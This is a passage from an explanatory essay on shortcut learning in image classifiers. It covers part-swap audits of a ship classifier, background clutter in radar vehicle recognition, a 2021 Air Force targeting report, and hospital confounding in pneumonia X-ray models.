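A composite ship has seams and stretched surfaces, which could change the classifier's answer by themselves. As a control, the program makes the same swap with a donor of the same type as the original ship. This leaves similar marks but shouldn't change the correct label. The corrected influence is

Inf_corrected = Inf_(donor of another type) − Inf_(donor of the same type)

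The subtraction works only if both kinds of donor leave equally bad marks. They may not, because the program picks donors of another type for their similar proportions but donors of the same type at random. The same-type donors could therefore fit worse, and the correction would then subtract too much. However, when Mohammad and Younis picked both kinds at random, the hull-share changed only from 51 to 52 per cent on a sample of 61 ships.

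This check can't rule out a mismatch that arises only between ship types. A tanker's deck next to a container ship's cargo might cause the classifier to make errors because the combination is odd, even if the seams are clean. Mohammad and Younis acknowledge this possibility and suggest repeating the swaps with a generative image editor, which would leave different marks.

### A test with planted hulls

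To test whether the swaps detect a known shortcut, the researchers built one into the training pictures. They trained models to tell two classes of ship apart by the superstructure, and grafted one of two fixed hulls onto each ship. The hull matched the label in 90 per cent of the training pictures and was unrelated to it in the test pictures. They trained 45 models, using three pairs of hulls and five training methods, with three runs of each combination. They then exchanged the two hulls in the test pictures and counted how many answers changed.

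| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Answers changed by the hull swap |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard training** | 19.7% | 56.3% |
| **Subsampling** | 24.4% | 50.4% |
| **Just Train Twice** | 25.0% | 52.9% |
| **GroupDRO** | 47.1% | 26.9% |
| **DFR** | 65.3% | 12.3% |

Across the 45 models, the correlation between the two measures was −0.94. Swapping the hulls of a fishing boat and a yacht, the pair closest to the piracy example, changed 52 per cent of answers after standard training and 13 per cent after DFR.

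The models might simply have memorised the two grafted hulls, so for one pair the researchers also swapped in a third hull that the models had never seen. This changed 23 per cent of answers after standard training and 12 per cent after DFR, while exchanging the familiar hulls changed 79 and 8 per cent respectively. Both swaps changed more answers after standard training than after DFR, but much of the measured reliance was on the two familiar hulls in particular.

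The strong correlation with worst-group accuracy is not very surprising, because the worst group consists of ships whose hull usually goes with the other label, and the swap turns typical ships into ships of that kind. The experiment shows that part swaps can detect a strong shortcut, but worst-group accuracy detected it too. Swaps are more useful when there are no group labels, as with most real collections of ship photographs. They also seem more informative than attribution maps. In a related test with tinted hulls, the share of answers that changed varied by 27 percentage points between training methods, while the share of each map that fell on the hull varied by at most 5 points.

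### The MARVEL ship photographs

For a realistic task, Mohammad and Younis used part of MARVEL, a collection of 2 million photographs that hobbyists had uploaded to the website Shipspotting. *Generic and attribute-specific deep representations for maritime vessels* describes the collection and how its makers arrived at 26 classes. They started with the 50 most common ship types and merged those that a network often confused, provided the merged class made sense to a person. For example, they put crude oil tankers and oil product tankers in one class because the two differ mainly in their cargo, which the photographs don't show. They dropped seven types, including general cargo ships, mostly because these overlapped with several others. The makers also kept all the pictures of any one ship in either the training data or the test data.

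Photographs from such a website can contain other shortcuts. In *Towards Explainable Visual Vessel Recognition Using Fine-Grained Classification and Image Retrieval*, Karus, Schwenker and colleagues collected warship pictures from a ship-spotting site and noted that some ships visit certain ports more often than others. A classifier could learn to recognize the port, or a photographer's habits, instead of the ship. When the team selected pictures that varied more in photographer, date, vessel and port, the accuracy of standard classifiers dropped significantly. The drop is consistent with the use of such shortcuts, but removing near-duplicates would also make the test harder. Part swaps can't show which explanation is right because they don't change the background.

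### What the ship classifier relied on

The classifier in the main experiment was a convolutional network that named the right type in 77.6 per cent of the test photographs. Mohammad and Younis made all 64 combinations for 277 ships, with these results:

| Part | Influence, donor of another type | Influence, donor of the same type | Corrected influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hull, forward** | 0.137 | 0.092 | 0.045 |
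| **Hull, middle** | 0.211 | 0.139 | 0.072 |
| **Hull, aft** | 0.138 | 0.090 | 0.048 |
| **Superstructure, forward** | 0.150 | 0.107 | 0.043 |
| **Superstructure, middle** | 0.284 | 0.177 | 0.107 |
| **Superstructure, aft** | 0.153 | 0.113 | 0.040 |

The hull-share is 46 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 41 to 52. About two thirds of the uncorrected influence also appeared with donors of the same type, so an audit without this control would have overestimated every part's influence by a factor of about three. Errors in separating hull from superstructure seem to matter little, since replacing the network's deck lines with hand-marked ones on 194 ships changed the hull-share by less than one percentage point.

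Replacing a single part made the classifier misidentify the type of 44 per cent of the ships. Each ship had 24 chances to fail (six parts from each of four donors), and one failure was enough to count. On a common set of ships, using eight donors instead of four raised the figure from 45 to 52 per cent. The 44 per cent figure also includes failures caused by the editing, since the same-type correction applies only to the influences. It therefore measures how easily these edits can cause errors, and can't be used to predict how many ships the classifier would get wrong at sea.

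The researchers then ran 476 tests in which they replaced a ship's entire hull with that of another type but kept its own superstructure. The classifier named the type that matched the superstructure 73 per cent of the time and the type that matched the hull 4.8 per cent of the time. It named a third type in the remaining 22 per cent or so.

### Sensitivity, sufficiency and shortcuts

A hull-share of 46 per cent is compatible with a success rate of 4.8 per cent because the hull-share measures how sensitive the classifier is to changes in the hull, while the conflict test measures whether a hull is sufficient to determine the answer. A strange hull can make the classifier less certain, or push it towards a third type, without making it name the type the hull came from. The donor hull still had some specific effect, since 4.8 per cent is more than the 1.1 per cent or so that each of the other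 25 types would have received if the 27 per cent of answers that did not match the superstructure had been spread evenly.

Researchers have had a similar dispute about whether image networks rely on shape or texture. When the two conflict, as with the cat in elephant skin, networks often follow the texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) argues that such forced choices don't measure reliance, and proposes suppressing one feature at a time and measuring the loss of accuracy. Its results pointed towards local shape. But Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, point out that accuracy also falls further when an edit destroys more of the information about the class. They score the damage done by an edit as

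SDI = 1 − J_edited / J_clean

where J is the variation between classes divided by the variation within them, calculated from simple image features. When they compared blurring (which suppresses texture) with distortion (which suppresses shape) at similar levels of damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring. The conclusion had reversed.

The same objection applies to the hull-share. Swapping a hull may remove more or less information about a ship's type than swapping a superstructure, and Mohammad and Younis don't measure how much each part contains. If hulls carry nearly half of the visible evidence, a hull-share of 46 per cent is reasonable.

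Conflict tests also have a weakness, because the cue a classifier favours depends partly on how many pixels each cue covers, according to *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022). Cue size probably doesn't explain the ship result, because the superstructure covered about 49 per cent of the average ship in the hand-marked set, so the two cues were about the same size.

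The hull is a shortcut only if its link to ship type weakens where people use the classifier. The experiment does not test this, so these results do not show that the hull is a shortcut. Some types have distinctive hulls, and a classifier should use them. The planted hulls were a shortcut because the researchers created their link to ship type and removed it from the test pictures.

### Corrections without group labels

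Natural photographs have no "hull group" labels, so the researchers could test only corrections that don't need them. They trained each model three times and compared it with a model from standard training, counting only the ships that both classified correctly.

| Training method | Hull-share | Change from standard training, in points | Ships mislabelled after one swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard training** | 39.4% | – | 51.3% |
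| **CutMix** (pastes a rectangle from another picture) | 39.6% | +0.2 | 42.0% |
| **Hull randomisation** (gives half the ships another hull) | 40.8% | +1.2 | 54.8% |
| **Just Train Twice** | 39.9% | +0.2 | 50.5% |
| **Learning from Failure** (gives more weight to pictures that a deliberately biased model finds hard) | 41.7% | +2.2 | 53.8% |
| **AFR** | 39.9% | +0.6 | 47.8% |
| **Background swapping** | 46.1% | +6.9 | 73.3% |

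No method reduced the hull-share. The audit used only about 70 ships per model and could detect changes of about 4 points, so it may have missed smaller reductions. The hull-share after standard training also differs from the 46 per cent in the main experiment, and it was around 50 per cent in other samples. So only comparisons on the same ships are informative, and Mohammad and Younis would not trust a gap of 3 to 5 points.

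Background swapping raised the hull-share by more than the margin of error. A model that can't use the background has to rely more on the ship, and here it seems to have relied more on the hull. This could still be an improvement if the background was the worse shortcut, but the audit doesn't measure which shortcut is worse.

Mohammad and Younis conclude that a correction needs group labels to reduce reliance on the hull. The two tables support this less well than they appear to. DFR succeeded on planted hulls and AFR failed on natural ones, but neither was tested on the other's task. Subsampling used group labels, yet 50 per cent of answers still depended on the planted hulls. And if the natural hulls are legitimate evidence, the methods in the second table had no shortcut to remove. Hull randomisation breaks the link between hull and label directly, but it did not work because half the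 training ships kept their own hulls, so the hull remained a useful clue.

The preprint needs replication by another team. Its composites are plausible ships but don't look like real photographs, and its experiments on other data are small. On SeaShips, a second maritime collection, the hull-share was 31 per cent, measured on 48 ships. The researchers have released their code and lists of ships, which should make replication easier.

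### An audit for vessel size

Part swaps can't show whether a classifier treats small boats as pirates, because every composite has the outline and size of the original vessel. A classifier that used only size would give the same output for all 64 combinations, so every part would have an influence of zero. The navy in the piracy example needs an edit that changes only the vessel's size.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-E*, provide a procedure for animals. They cut out the animal, fill the hole with background, rescale the animal and blend it back in with a generative model. They blend it because simple pasting leaves visible edges. On a standard measure of distance from real pictures, where lower is better, pasted pictures scored 50.6 and blended ones 32.6.

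This procedure needs two changes for boats. Li and colleagues rescale an animal about its centre. Shrinking a boat that way would lift it out of the water, so the navy should keep the waterline fixed. The navy should also keep ladders and people at their original size, since they don't grow with the vessel.

#### Real size and distance

A boat can look small because it is small or because it is far away. In a level picture over a flat sea, the horizon separates the two:

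vessel height = camera height × (vessel's height in pixels) / (pixels from its waterline up to the horizon)

With a camera 10 metres above the water, a boat 20 pixels tall with its waterline 100 pixels below the horizon is 2 metres high. Enlarging the boat to 80 pixels without moving its waterline makes it an 8-metre-high vessel at the same distance. Shrinking the original boat to 10 pixels and moving its waterline to 50 pixels below the horizon makes it the same boat twice as far away. The navy should test the classifier with both edits. A classifier that reacts equally to both is responding to the boat's size in the picture and may confuse distant ships with small ones.

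The navy has to make the edits in the full camera frame, before any other processing. Many systems crop each vessel and enlarge the crop to a standard size, which would undo most of the change if the navy edited only the crop.

#### Controls and counting

The navy also needs a control edit, in which the program cuts out the vessel and blends it back at its original size. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses a similar control for a generative editor. On 500 pictures, telling the editor to remove an object changed a model's answers by about 0.06 more, on a scale from 0 to 1, than telling it to preserve the picture. The navy's control should also enlarge the vessel and shrink it again, because resizing blurs fine detail.

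Editors can also alter things outside the target, which Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) call "edits leakage" in *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) checks for this by requiring enough change inside the intended region and very little outside it. The navy could discard pictures that fail the same check, for instance because the editor removed a wave or added a ladder.

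The result is the share of threat labels that change after resizing, minus the share that change after the control edit. If resizing changed the label on 100 of 400 vessels and the control changed it on 20, the difference would be 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5.

A perfect size edit to the 2,000 invented pictures would change 1,590 (79.5 per cent) of the labels the original model gives, since that model calls a vessel a pirate if it is small or has visible gear. The edit would change no labels from the model that uses only gear, or from a model that calls every vessel in patrol footage a pirate. Because the size edit can't detect the camera shortcut, that shortcut needs its own test, such as filming the same boats with both cameras.

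A classifier could also pass by inferring size from shape. MARVEL describes a network trained to estimate ships' lengths from photographs with no information about scale, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.90 with the true lengths. A tanker shrunk to the size of a skiff still looks like a tanker, so the resizing might not change the answer of a classifier that calls anything shaped like a skiff a pirate. To catch this, the navy should add photographs, taken in similar conditions, of real benign vessels that differ in length and shape but carry similar equipment on deck.

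Some reliance on size may be right. On the invented coast, small vessels are 1.19 times as common among pirates as among benign traffic, and large vessels are 0.25 times as common. Shrinking a large vessel should therefore multiply the odds of piracy by 1.19/0.25, or about 4.75. In the original model, it multiplies them by 171. The navy can make this comparison directly if the classifier reports probabilities.

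## Military target recognition: the tank story, radar backgrounds and a failed sensor change

The navy's size audit changes the vessel and keeps its surroundings. Another test hides the object and checks whether a classifier can still identify its class from the surroundings. Researchers have studied this question since 2004 using radar images of military vehicles. Their measurements are much better evidence than the old story about a neural network that looked for tanks or a general's brief account of a targeting algorithm that failed.

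### The tank story

In a common version of the tank story, the US Army wanted a neural network that could find tanks hidden among trees. The network classified every photograph correctly, including those the researchers had held back for testing, but on a new set it did no better than chance. In the first set, all the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and all those without on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

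In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern Branwen collected versions of the story published from 1992 onwards and found that they differ on almost every detail. The tanks were photographed in sunshine in Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's 1992 version and under cloud in Neil Fraser's 1998 version. Marvin Minsky blamed two rolls of film that a laboratory had developed differently. In Blay Whitby's version, the clue was the angle of the shadows, because the photographer took the tanks in the morning and the empty range after lunch. A 2002 university lecture set the story in the 1991 Gulf War, with robot tanks opening fire on hazy days. One man remembered hearing it told about pigeons in 1984. Nobody names the researchers or cites a report, and any citations lead only to other versions of the story.

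The tank story most likely began with a question at a conference. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, recalled in 2013 that about fifty years earlier he had heard a talk on a network that detected tanks, and had suggested that it was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. Branwen thinks the talk described work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who published a tank-recognition system in 1964. Neither their paper nor Kanal's later recollections mentions a failure. Kanal wrote that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Preliminary studies for the project also used a filter that removes absolute brightness, so the system would have had trouble learning to tell pictures apart that way.

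Part of this reconstruction is guesswork, since Fredkin did not name the speaker. Without a primary source, the story can illustrate what a shortcut is, but it isn't evidence that a military system failed or of how often such failures occur. Such a failure may still have happened.

Documented cases can do that too. Branwen quotes Thomas Dietterich, whose team trained a classifier on photographs of 54 classes of insects in alcohol. Student workers photographed one box, and therefore one class, at a time. Different bubbles formed in the alcohol on different days, so the classifier learned to identify the classes by the bubbles. In a 2017 competition to identify fish in photographs from fishing boats, the boat indicated the kind of fish. The network that told wolves from dogs by the snow also existed, but its makers had trained it badly on purpose to find out whether people would notice.

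Branwen doubts that the problem is very common or serious in practice. Developers usually start from a network pretrained on varied photographs, standardise the brightness of their pictures and alter them at random during training. These steps make a modern network unlikely to rely on average brightness, and accuracy on new data usually falls, but not drastically. The radar experiments show how far this reassurance applies to other features of the background.

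### Ten vehicles on the same grass

MSTAR, short for Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition, is a public set of radar pictures that Sandia National Laboratory collected for the American military in the 1990s. An aircraft with a synthetic aperture radar imaged, from all sides, ten types of military vehicle, including tanks, personnel carriers and a bulldozer. Each picture has one vehicle at its centre. In the standard test, a network trains on 3,671 pictures taken with the radar pointing 17 degrees below the horizontal and classifies 3,203 taken at 15 degrees. Modern networks get about 99 per cent right. More than half of the studies in the field still use MSTAR, according to *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a newer dataset.

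A radar picture of a vehicle has three regions: the bright vehicle, its shadow, which is the dark area behind it that the beam can't reach, and the *clutter*, which is the echo from the surrounding ground. The ground in MSTAR is flat grassland, and Liu and colleagues note that most of the public pictures come from a single location. Very little therefore changes between training and the standard test except the viewing angle, which differs by two degrees.

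*ATR of battlefield targets by SAR* (Schumacher and Rosenbach, 2004) compared MSTAR with a British dataset. According to Shaya's *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026), that paper and a 2005 follow-up found that several recognition methods scored well by exploiting background clutter that was identical in the training and test pictures. They warned against expecting the same scores in real conditions.

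It is not obvious why grass should identify a vehicle. Perhaps each vehicle stood on its own patch of ground throughout, but the collection details that could settle this are not public. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, point out that the height, density and water content of vegetation all affect its echo. They measured a signal-to-clutter ratio for each class:

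SCR = 20 · log₁₀(mean brightness of the vehicle / mean brightness of the clutter)

In the training pictures, the ratio of the target's brightness to that of the ground around it ranged from 9.3 decibels (about 2.9 times as bright) for the BTR70, a personnel carrier, to 16.7 decibels (about 6.9 times) for the ZSU234, an air-defence vehicle. In the test pictures, the ratios for these two vehicles were 9.4 and 17.3 decibels, and the ten classes ranked in the same order apart from one tie, so a network that learned the ratio in training could use it again in the test.

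Li and colleagues treat this ratio as a property of the background, but it also rises when the vehicle itself reflects more strongly, which may be legitimate evidence of its type. The brightness of the ground is ambiguous too, because the software that produced their pictures scales each one to a fixed range, making the ground around a bright vehicle darker. To show that the ground alone reveals the vehicle's class, a researcher has to remove the vehicle and also prevent its brightness from affecting the rest of the picture.

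### Hiding the vehicle

Shaya set the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128 by 128 picture to zero, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. He adjusted the contrast using only the visible pixels, then trained a network on these frames and tested it on others. It identified the vehicle correctly 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. An earlier team had reached just over 40 per cent from clutter alone in 2018. When Shaya hid a smaller square, accuracy rose only to 74.9 per cent, so the identifying information is spread through the ground rather than concentrated next to the vehicle.

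The network had been pretrained on photographs. Pretraining and standardised contrast, two of the safeguards on Branwen's list, therefore left the background clue intact.

ATRNet-STAR was meant to be a harder and more realistic successor to MSTAR. It covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes at four depression angles. Shaya trained and tested networks on the whole picture, on the background alone, and on a square around the vehicle with everything else hidden.

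| Test | Whole picture | Background only | Vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MSTAR, standard test** | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| **ATRNet-STAR, random split** | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| **ATRNet-STAR, new scenes** | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

For the last row, the networks trained on pictures from sandstone and bare soil, and the test pictures came from a factory, an urban area and woodland. The background was now almost useless, because a network given only the position of the hidden square scored 5.2 per cent, nearly as much as one given the new backgrounds. Position helps a little because vehicles in this dataset are not always centred. Hiding the background raised accuracy by 8 points, so the network given the whole picture must have been using the background, which lowered its accuracy on unfamiliar ground.

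The first two rows can't show this, because they come from networks trained on backgrounds alone. Their scores measure how much information the background contains, but a network trained on whole images might not use that information. SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, scored 4 to 6 points higher than the other network on familiar backgrounds, and Shaya concludes that it relies on them more. The scores show only that it can extract more information from them. In the new scenes, hiding the background raised SARATR-X's score by 9.3 points and the other network's by 8.0, a small difference.

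Background also explains only part of the failure in new scenes. With the background hidden, accuracy still fell from 94.7 per cent in the training scenes to 30.8 per cent. Some of that drop may be due to background that remained in view. The visible square was 80 pixels on a side and the typical vehicle's box is 45, so about two thirds of the square lay outside the box. Nearby walls and trees may also change the echo from the vehicle itself. An accuracy of 22.8 per cent is nine times the guessing rate, so Branwen is right that performance on new data need not fall to nothing, but a classifier that accurate would be little use for choosing a target.

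### Dividing the decision among vehicle, shadow and clutter

Other researchers train a network on whole pictures and hide regions only when they test it. In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues blacked out each region of the MSTAR test pictures in turn. According to Shaya's summary, the network's accuracy fell from 98 per cent to 33 per cent when the background clutter was hidden and to 27 per cent when the vehicle was hidden, while hiding the shadow had the least effect.

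Different training could explain the gap between the 33 per cent and the table's 98.5 per cent for the vehicle alone. Shaya's network learned from pictures without surroundings. Belloni's training pictures included no vehicles on a black background, and an unfamiliar kind of picture can cause errors by itself. Geng and colleagues avoided the black area in 2023 by replacing the clutter with other clutter. Accuracy fell to between 50 and 60 per cent, which is more direct evidence that networks trained on MSTAR rely on the ground.

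Li and colleagues divided the credit among the three regions with the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result among the players who produced it. For clutter (C), with the vehicle as target (T) and the shadow as S, it is

φ(C) = ⅓·[v(C) − v(∅)] + ⅙·[v(C,T) − v(T)] + ⅙·[v(C,S) − v(S)] + ⅓·[v(C,T,S) − v(T,S)]

Here v is the network's score for the correct class when only the listed regions are visible and faint noise fills the rest. Each bracket is the change in that score when the clutter is uncovered too. The weights make φ(C) the average of this change over the six possible orders of uncovering the three regions.

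They calculated each region's share for eight networks, five of which appear below. In a second experiment, they rescaled the clutter so that the signal-to-clutter ratio varied randomly between 11 and 14 decibels, regardless of class.

| Network (millions of parameters) | Vehicle | Shadow | Clutter | Clutter after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A-ConvNet** (0.3) | 44.5% | 19.6% | 35.9% | 6.6% |
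| **AM-CNN** (2.6) | 53.2% | 19.7% | 27.1% | 11.2% |
| **MVGGNet** (16.8) | 33.0% | 32.8% | 34.2% | 22.5% |
| **ResNet50** (23.5) | 36.5% | 25.7% | 37.8% | 36.3% |
| **ConvNeXt-Tiny** (27.8) | 27.4% | 23.0% | 49.7% | 45.3% |

In four of the eight networks, clutter contributed more than the vehicle. In A-ConvNet, showing the vehicle lowered the score for the right answer in the four classes with the lowest ratios. Clutter's share in that network rose early in training, much as size took an early lead in the invented pirate model. These shares were measured on partly hidden pictures, so they have the same weakness as the blackout test.

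Rescaling nearly removed the clutter's share in the smallest network but hardly changed it in the largest. Rescaling changes the ground's brightness but not its texture, so Li and colleagues conclude that large networks also memorise the texture. The largest networks had also been pretrained on photographs, so size may not be the only reason.

All eight networks did worse on the standard MSTAR test after rescaling. A-ConvNet fell from 95.7 to 90.3 per cent and ResNet50 from 98.0 to 93.3. Networks can score higher on this test by using the clutter, and it has no images from other ground where the corrected networks could do better. A developer who judged the correction by its MSTAR score would therefore reject it even if it helped elsewhere.

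### Why a random split fails

The middle row of Shaya's table comes from a random split, with 70 per cent of the pictures used for training and 30 per cent for testing. When a radar takes a series of pictures around a parked truck, those from neighbouring directions are almost duplicates. The probability that neither neighbour of a test picture is in the training set is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent. For the other 91 per cent of test pictures, the training set contains at least one picture of the same truck, on the same ground, from almost the same direction. The network can therefore score well by matching pictures, which probably explains part of the 63.3 per cent it scored from backgrounds alone.

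MSTAR's standard split has a fault similar to that of a random split, because its test images show the same ground as the training images, from an angle only two degrees different. A useful test set differs from the training data in the ways that real use will. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) says a recognition system must handle unseen imaging conditions and different sensors, among other things, so developers should keep whole sites, sensors and ranges of angle out of training, much as medical researchers test a classifier at another hospital.

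Belloni and colleagues did this on a small scale with model vehicles in a laboratory, using different backgrounds, turret positions and depression angles for training and testing. Shifting the training pictures and adding noise to them raised accuracy from 78.5 to 92.5 per cent. On MSTAR, shifting alone raised it only from 95.5 to 98.2. The alterations were not identical, but it is hard to tell which network is better when they all score above 95 per cent on a test.

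Holding out sites for testing is possible only if each class appears at several sites. ATRNet-STAR has only 11 of its 40 vehicle types on bare soil and 11 in woodland. The navy in the piracy example is worse off, because all its pirate pictures come from patrol cameras, and holding those out would leave no pirate pictures to train on.

The navy could still hide the vessels and train a second classifier on what remains. If that classifier could tell "pirate" from "benign", the camera or the scene must be revealing the class. The hidden area would have to be the same size in every picture, as Shaya's was within each experiment. A mask cut to fit each vessel would reveal the vessel's size, which the classifier could still use. Even with a proper mask, this test finds only shortcuts in the surroundings, so the navy would still need its size audit.

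### The Air Force account of 2021

The third case comes from a few sentences by Major General Daniel Simpson, then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, reported in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental target-recognition program first worked with a sensor that searched at a slant for one surface-to-surface missile. It then received data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program "actually was accurate maybe about 25 percent of the time", although "it was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". He blamed this on training with the wrong data.

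The headline presented the 90 per cent as a success rate that the program "thought" it had. Simpson's phrase could mean that the program's average confidence was 90 per cent, or that it gave nine answers in ten with high confidence. Neither is a measured accuracy. The article reports that the program performed well in the original conditions but gives no figure, so the 90 and 25 per cent can't be read as its accuracy before and after the change. Defense One also calls the change "a subtle tweak", although the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed.

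Later versions departed further from the original report. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* changed the missile to a surface-to-air one. Military Times wrote that the program had scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", but the original report doesn't mention any use outside a test. Unlike the tank story, this case has a named witness and a contemporary report. But it comes with no dataset, number of trials or list of classes, so 25 per cent can't be compared with guessing.

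#### Shortcut or missing coverage

A missile seen from above has a different outline from one seen at a slant, so a network trained only on slanted views could fail on overhead pictures even if it used only the missile's features. Simpson's remark about training data suggests this explanation, in which the training pictures covered too few viewing angles. The failure would instead come from a shortcut if the network had relied on something that merely accompanied the missile in the first set of pictures, such as the terrain.

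Shaya's experiments with depression angle show that a lack of coverage in the training data can be enough to lower accuracy. He trained networks on ATRNet-STAR with the same number of pictures each time and tested them at angles they had not seen. Accuracy averaged 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83 to 89 per cent at that angle. Adding training angles didn't help if the total number of pictures and the gap to the nearest angle stayed the same. The 26 per cent is not comparable with Simpson's 25 per cent, because choosing among 40 vehicles is a different task.

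Gaps in the training angles can also create a shortcut. In another of Shaya's experiments, 30 of the 40 vehicle types had training pictures at the test angle, while the other 10 had them only at an angle 45 degrees away. Accuracy on those 10 types was 9.0 per cent, compared with 22.4 per cent when no type had training pictures at the test angle. The network assigned 89.5 per cent of their pictures to one of the 30 types it had seen at that angle. It had apparently learned to use the angle as a sign that the vehicle was one of those 30. Shaya calls these errors confident, but reports only which class the network chose, not its confidence.

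Finding the cause of the failure in the Air Force test would require changing one condition at a time: the old sensor at a steep angle, the new sensor at the old angle, and one missile instead of several. Hiding the missile in the original pictures would show whether the classifier had relied on the background. No such tests are public, so the case shows only that the classifier failed under changed conditions, probably because its training data didn't cover them. It isn't evidence that the classifier had learned a shortcut.

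It does support a more general warning from Jatho and Kroll (2022) in *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in an American naval journal. They argue that the success rates claimed for target recognition systems come from experiments of limited scope, and that these systems give an answer even when none of their learned patterns applies. If a system's confidence stays high when it is wrong, an operator can't use that confidence to catch the error.

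The viewing angle is a better guide, because the system normally knows it. Shaya suggests comparing each new picture's angle with the closest angle among the training pictures of each candidate class, and passing the picture to an analyst when the gap is large. This check would have flagged the near-vertical pictures of missiles if the developers had recorded the angles in their training data. It would still miss pictures of unfamiliar ground taken from a familiar angle.

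## Chest X-rays: finding shortcuts nobody planted

Shaya could test for a background shortcut in radar images because earlier researchers had already suspected that classifiers relied on the ground. Developers often don't know which shortcut to test for, and chest X-rays are the best-studied case of this problem. Hospitals differ in their equipment, patients and routines, and a classifier can use any of these differences as a shortcut.

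### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The researchers trained networks on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and kept the Indiana X-rays for testing. They scored each network by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

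| Trained on | New patients from the same source | The other training hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| **NIH** | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| **Mount Sinai** | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| **Both** | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

When each network is tested on X-rays from the hospital or hospitals it was trained on, the one trained on both scores by far the highest, mostly because it could tell which hospital an X-ray came from. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2 per cent of NIH's, so Mount Sinai supplied about 91 per cent of the X-rays with pneumonia but only 20 per cent of those without it. A rule that ignores the X-ray and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient has an AUC of 0.861. When Zech and colleagues tested the combined network on each hospital separately, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, about the same as the networks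 trained on one hospital.

The combined network's 0.815 was still the highest of the three scores at Indiana. So the table is better evidence that its score at the hospitals it was trained on was inflated than that it got worse elsewhere. Indiana also had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the score there is uncertain by about 0.07 either way.

A second experiment isolated the effect of the hospital. The team assembled five training sets of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from each hospital and a pneumonia rate of 5 per cent overall. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

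| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly an X-ray's hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network scored on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on. Its scores on X-rays from Indiana fell as that link grew stronger, although their margins of error overlap.

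The combined network would also have raised many more false alarms at Indiana. With the threshold set to catch at least 95 per cent of pneumonia cases, 27.9 per cent of its positive results were correct at the training hospitals and 1.3 per cent at Indiana. As on the invented coast, the drop had two causes. Pneumonia was about a tenth as common at Indiana, and the likelihood ratio of a positive result fell from 3.2 to 1.3.

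### How a network can recognise a hospital

Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital system an X-ray came from instead of the disease. It was correct for more than 99.9 per cent of X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai and 95.6 per cent of those from Indiana. A network also distinguished portable X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department, with no errors on 6,254 images.

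The researchers learned why only when they looked at the X-rays. The wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's X-rays with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1 per cent) than in the emergency department (32.8 per cent), so even a network meant for one hospital could learn to use the scanner type as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

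This suggests a way to look for shortcuts without knowing what they look like. An auditor can train a network to predict each recorded fact about a picture's origin, and check whether that fact is correlated with the diagnosis. If the network succeeds and the correlation exists, a classifier could use that fact as a shortcut. As with the radar backgrounds, this doesn't show that a classifier does use it, so the auditor also needs an experiment like the one with the five collections.

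### COVID-19 and the limits of outside tests

In 2020, many research groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The disease was new, so they had few images, and often all the COVID-19 cases came from one collection and all the other patients from another. Joseph Janizek called this worst-case confounding in an account by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), and said that it lets a system "just learn to recognize datasets". Breaking down the results by group can't reveal the fault in such data, as with the stars and moons.

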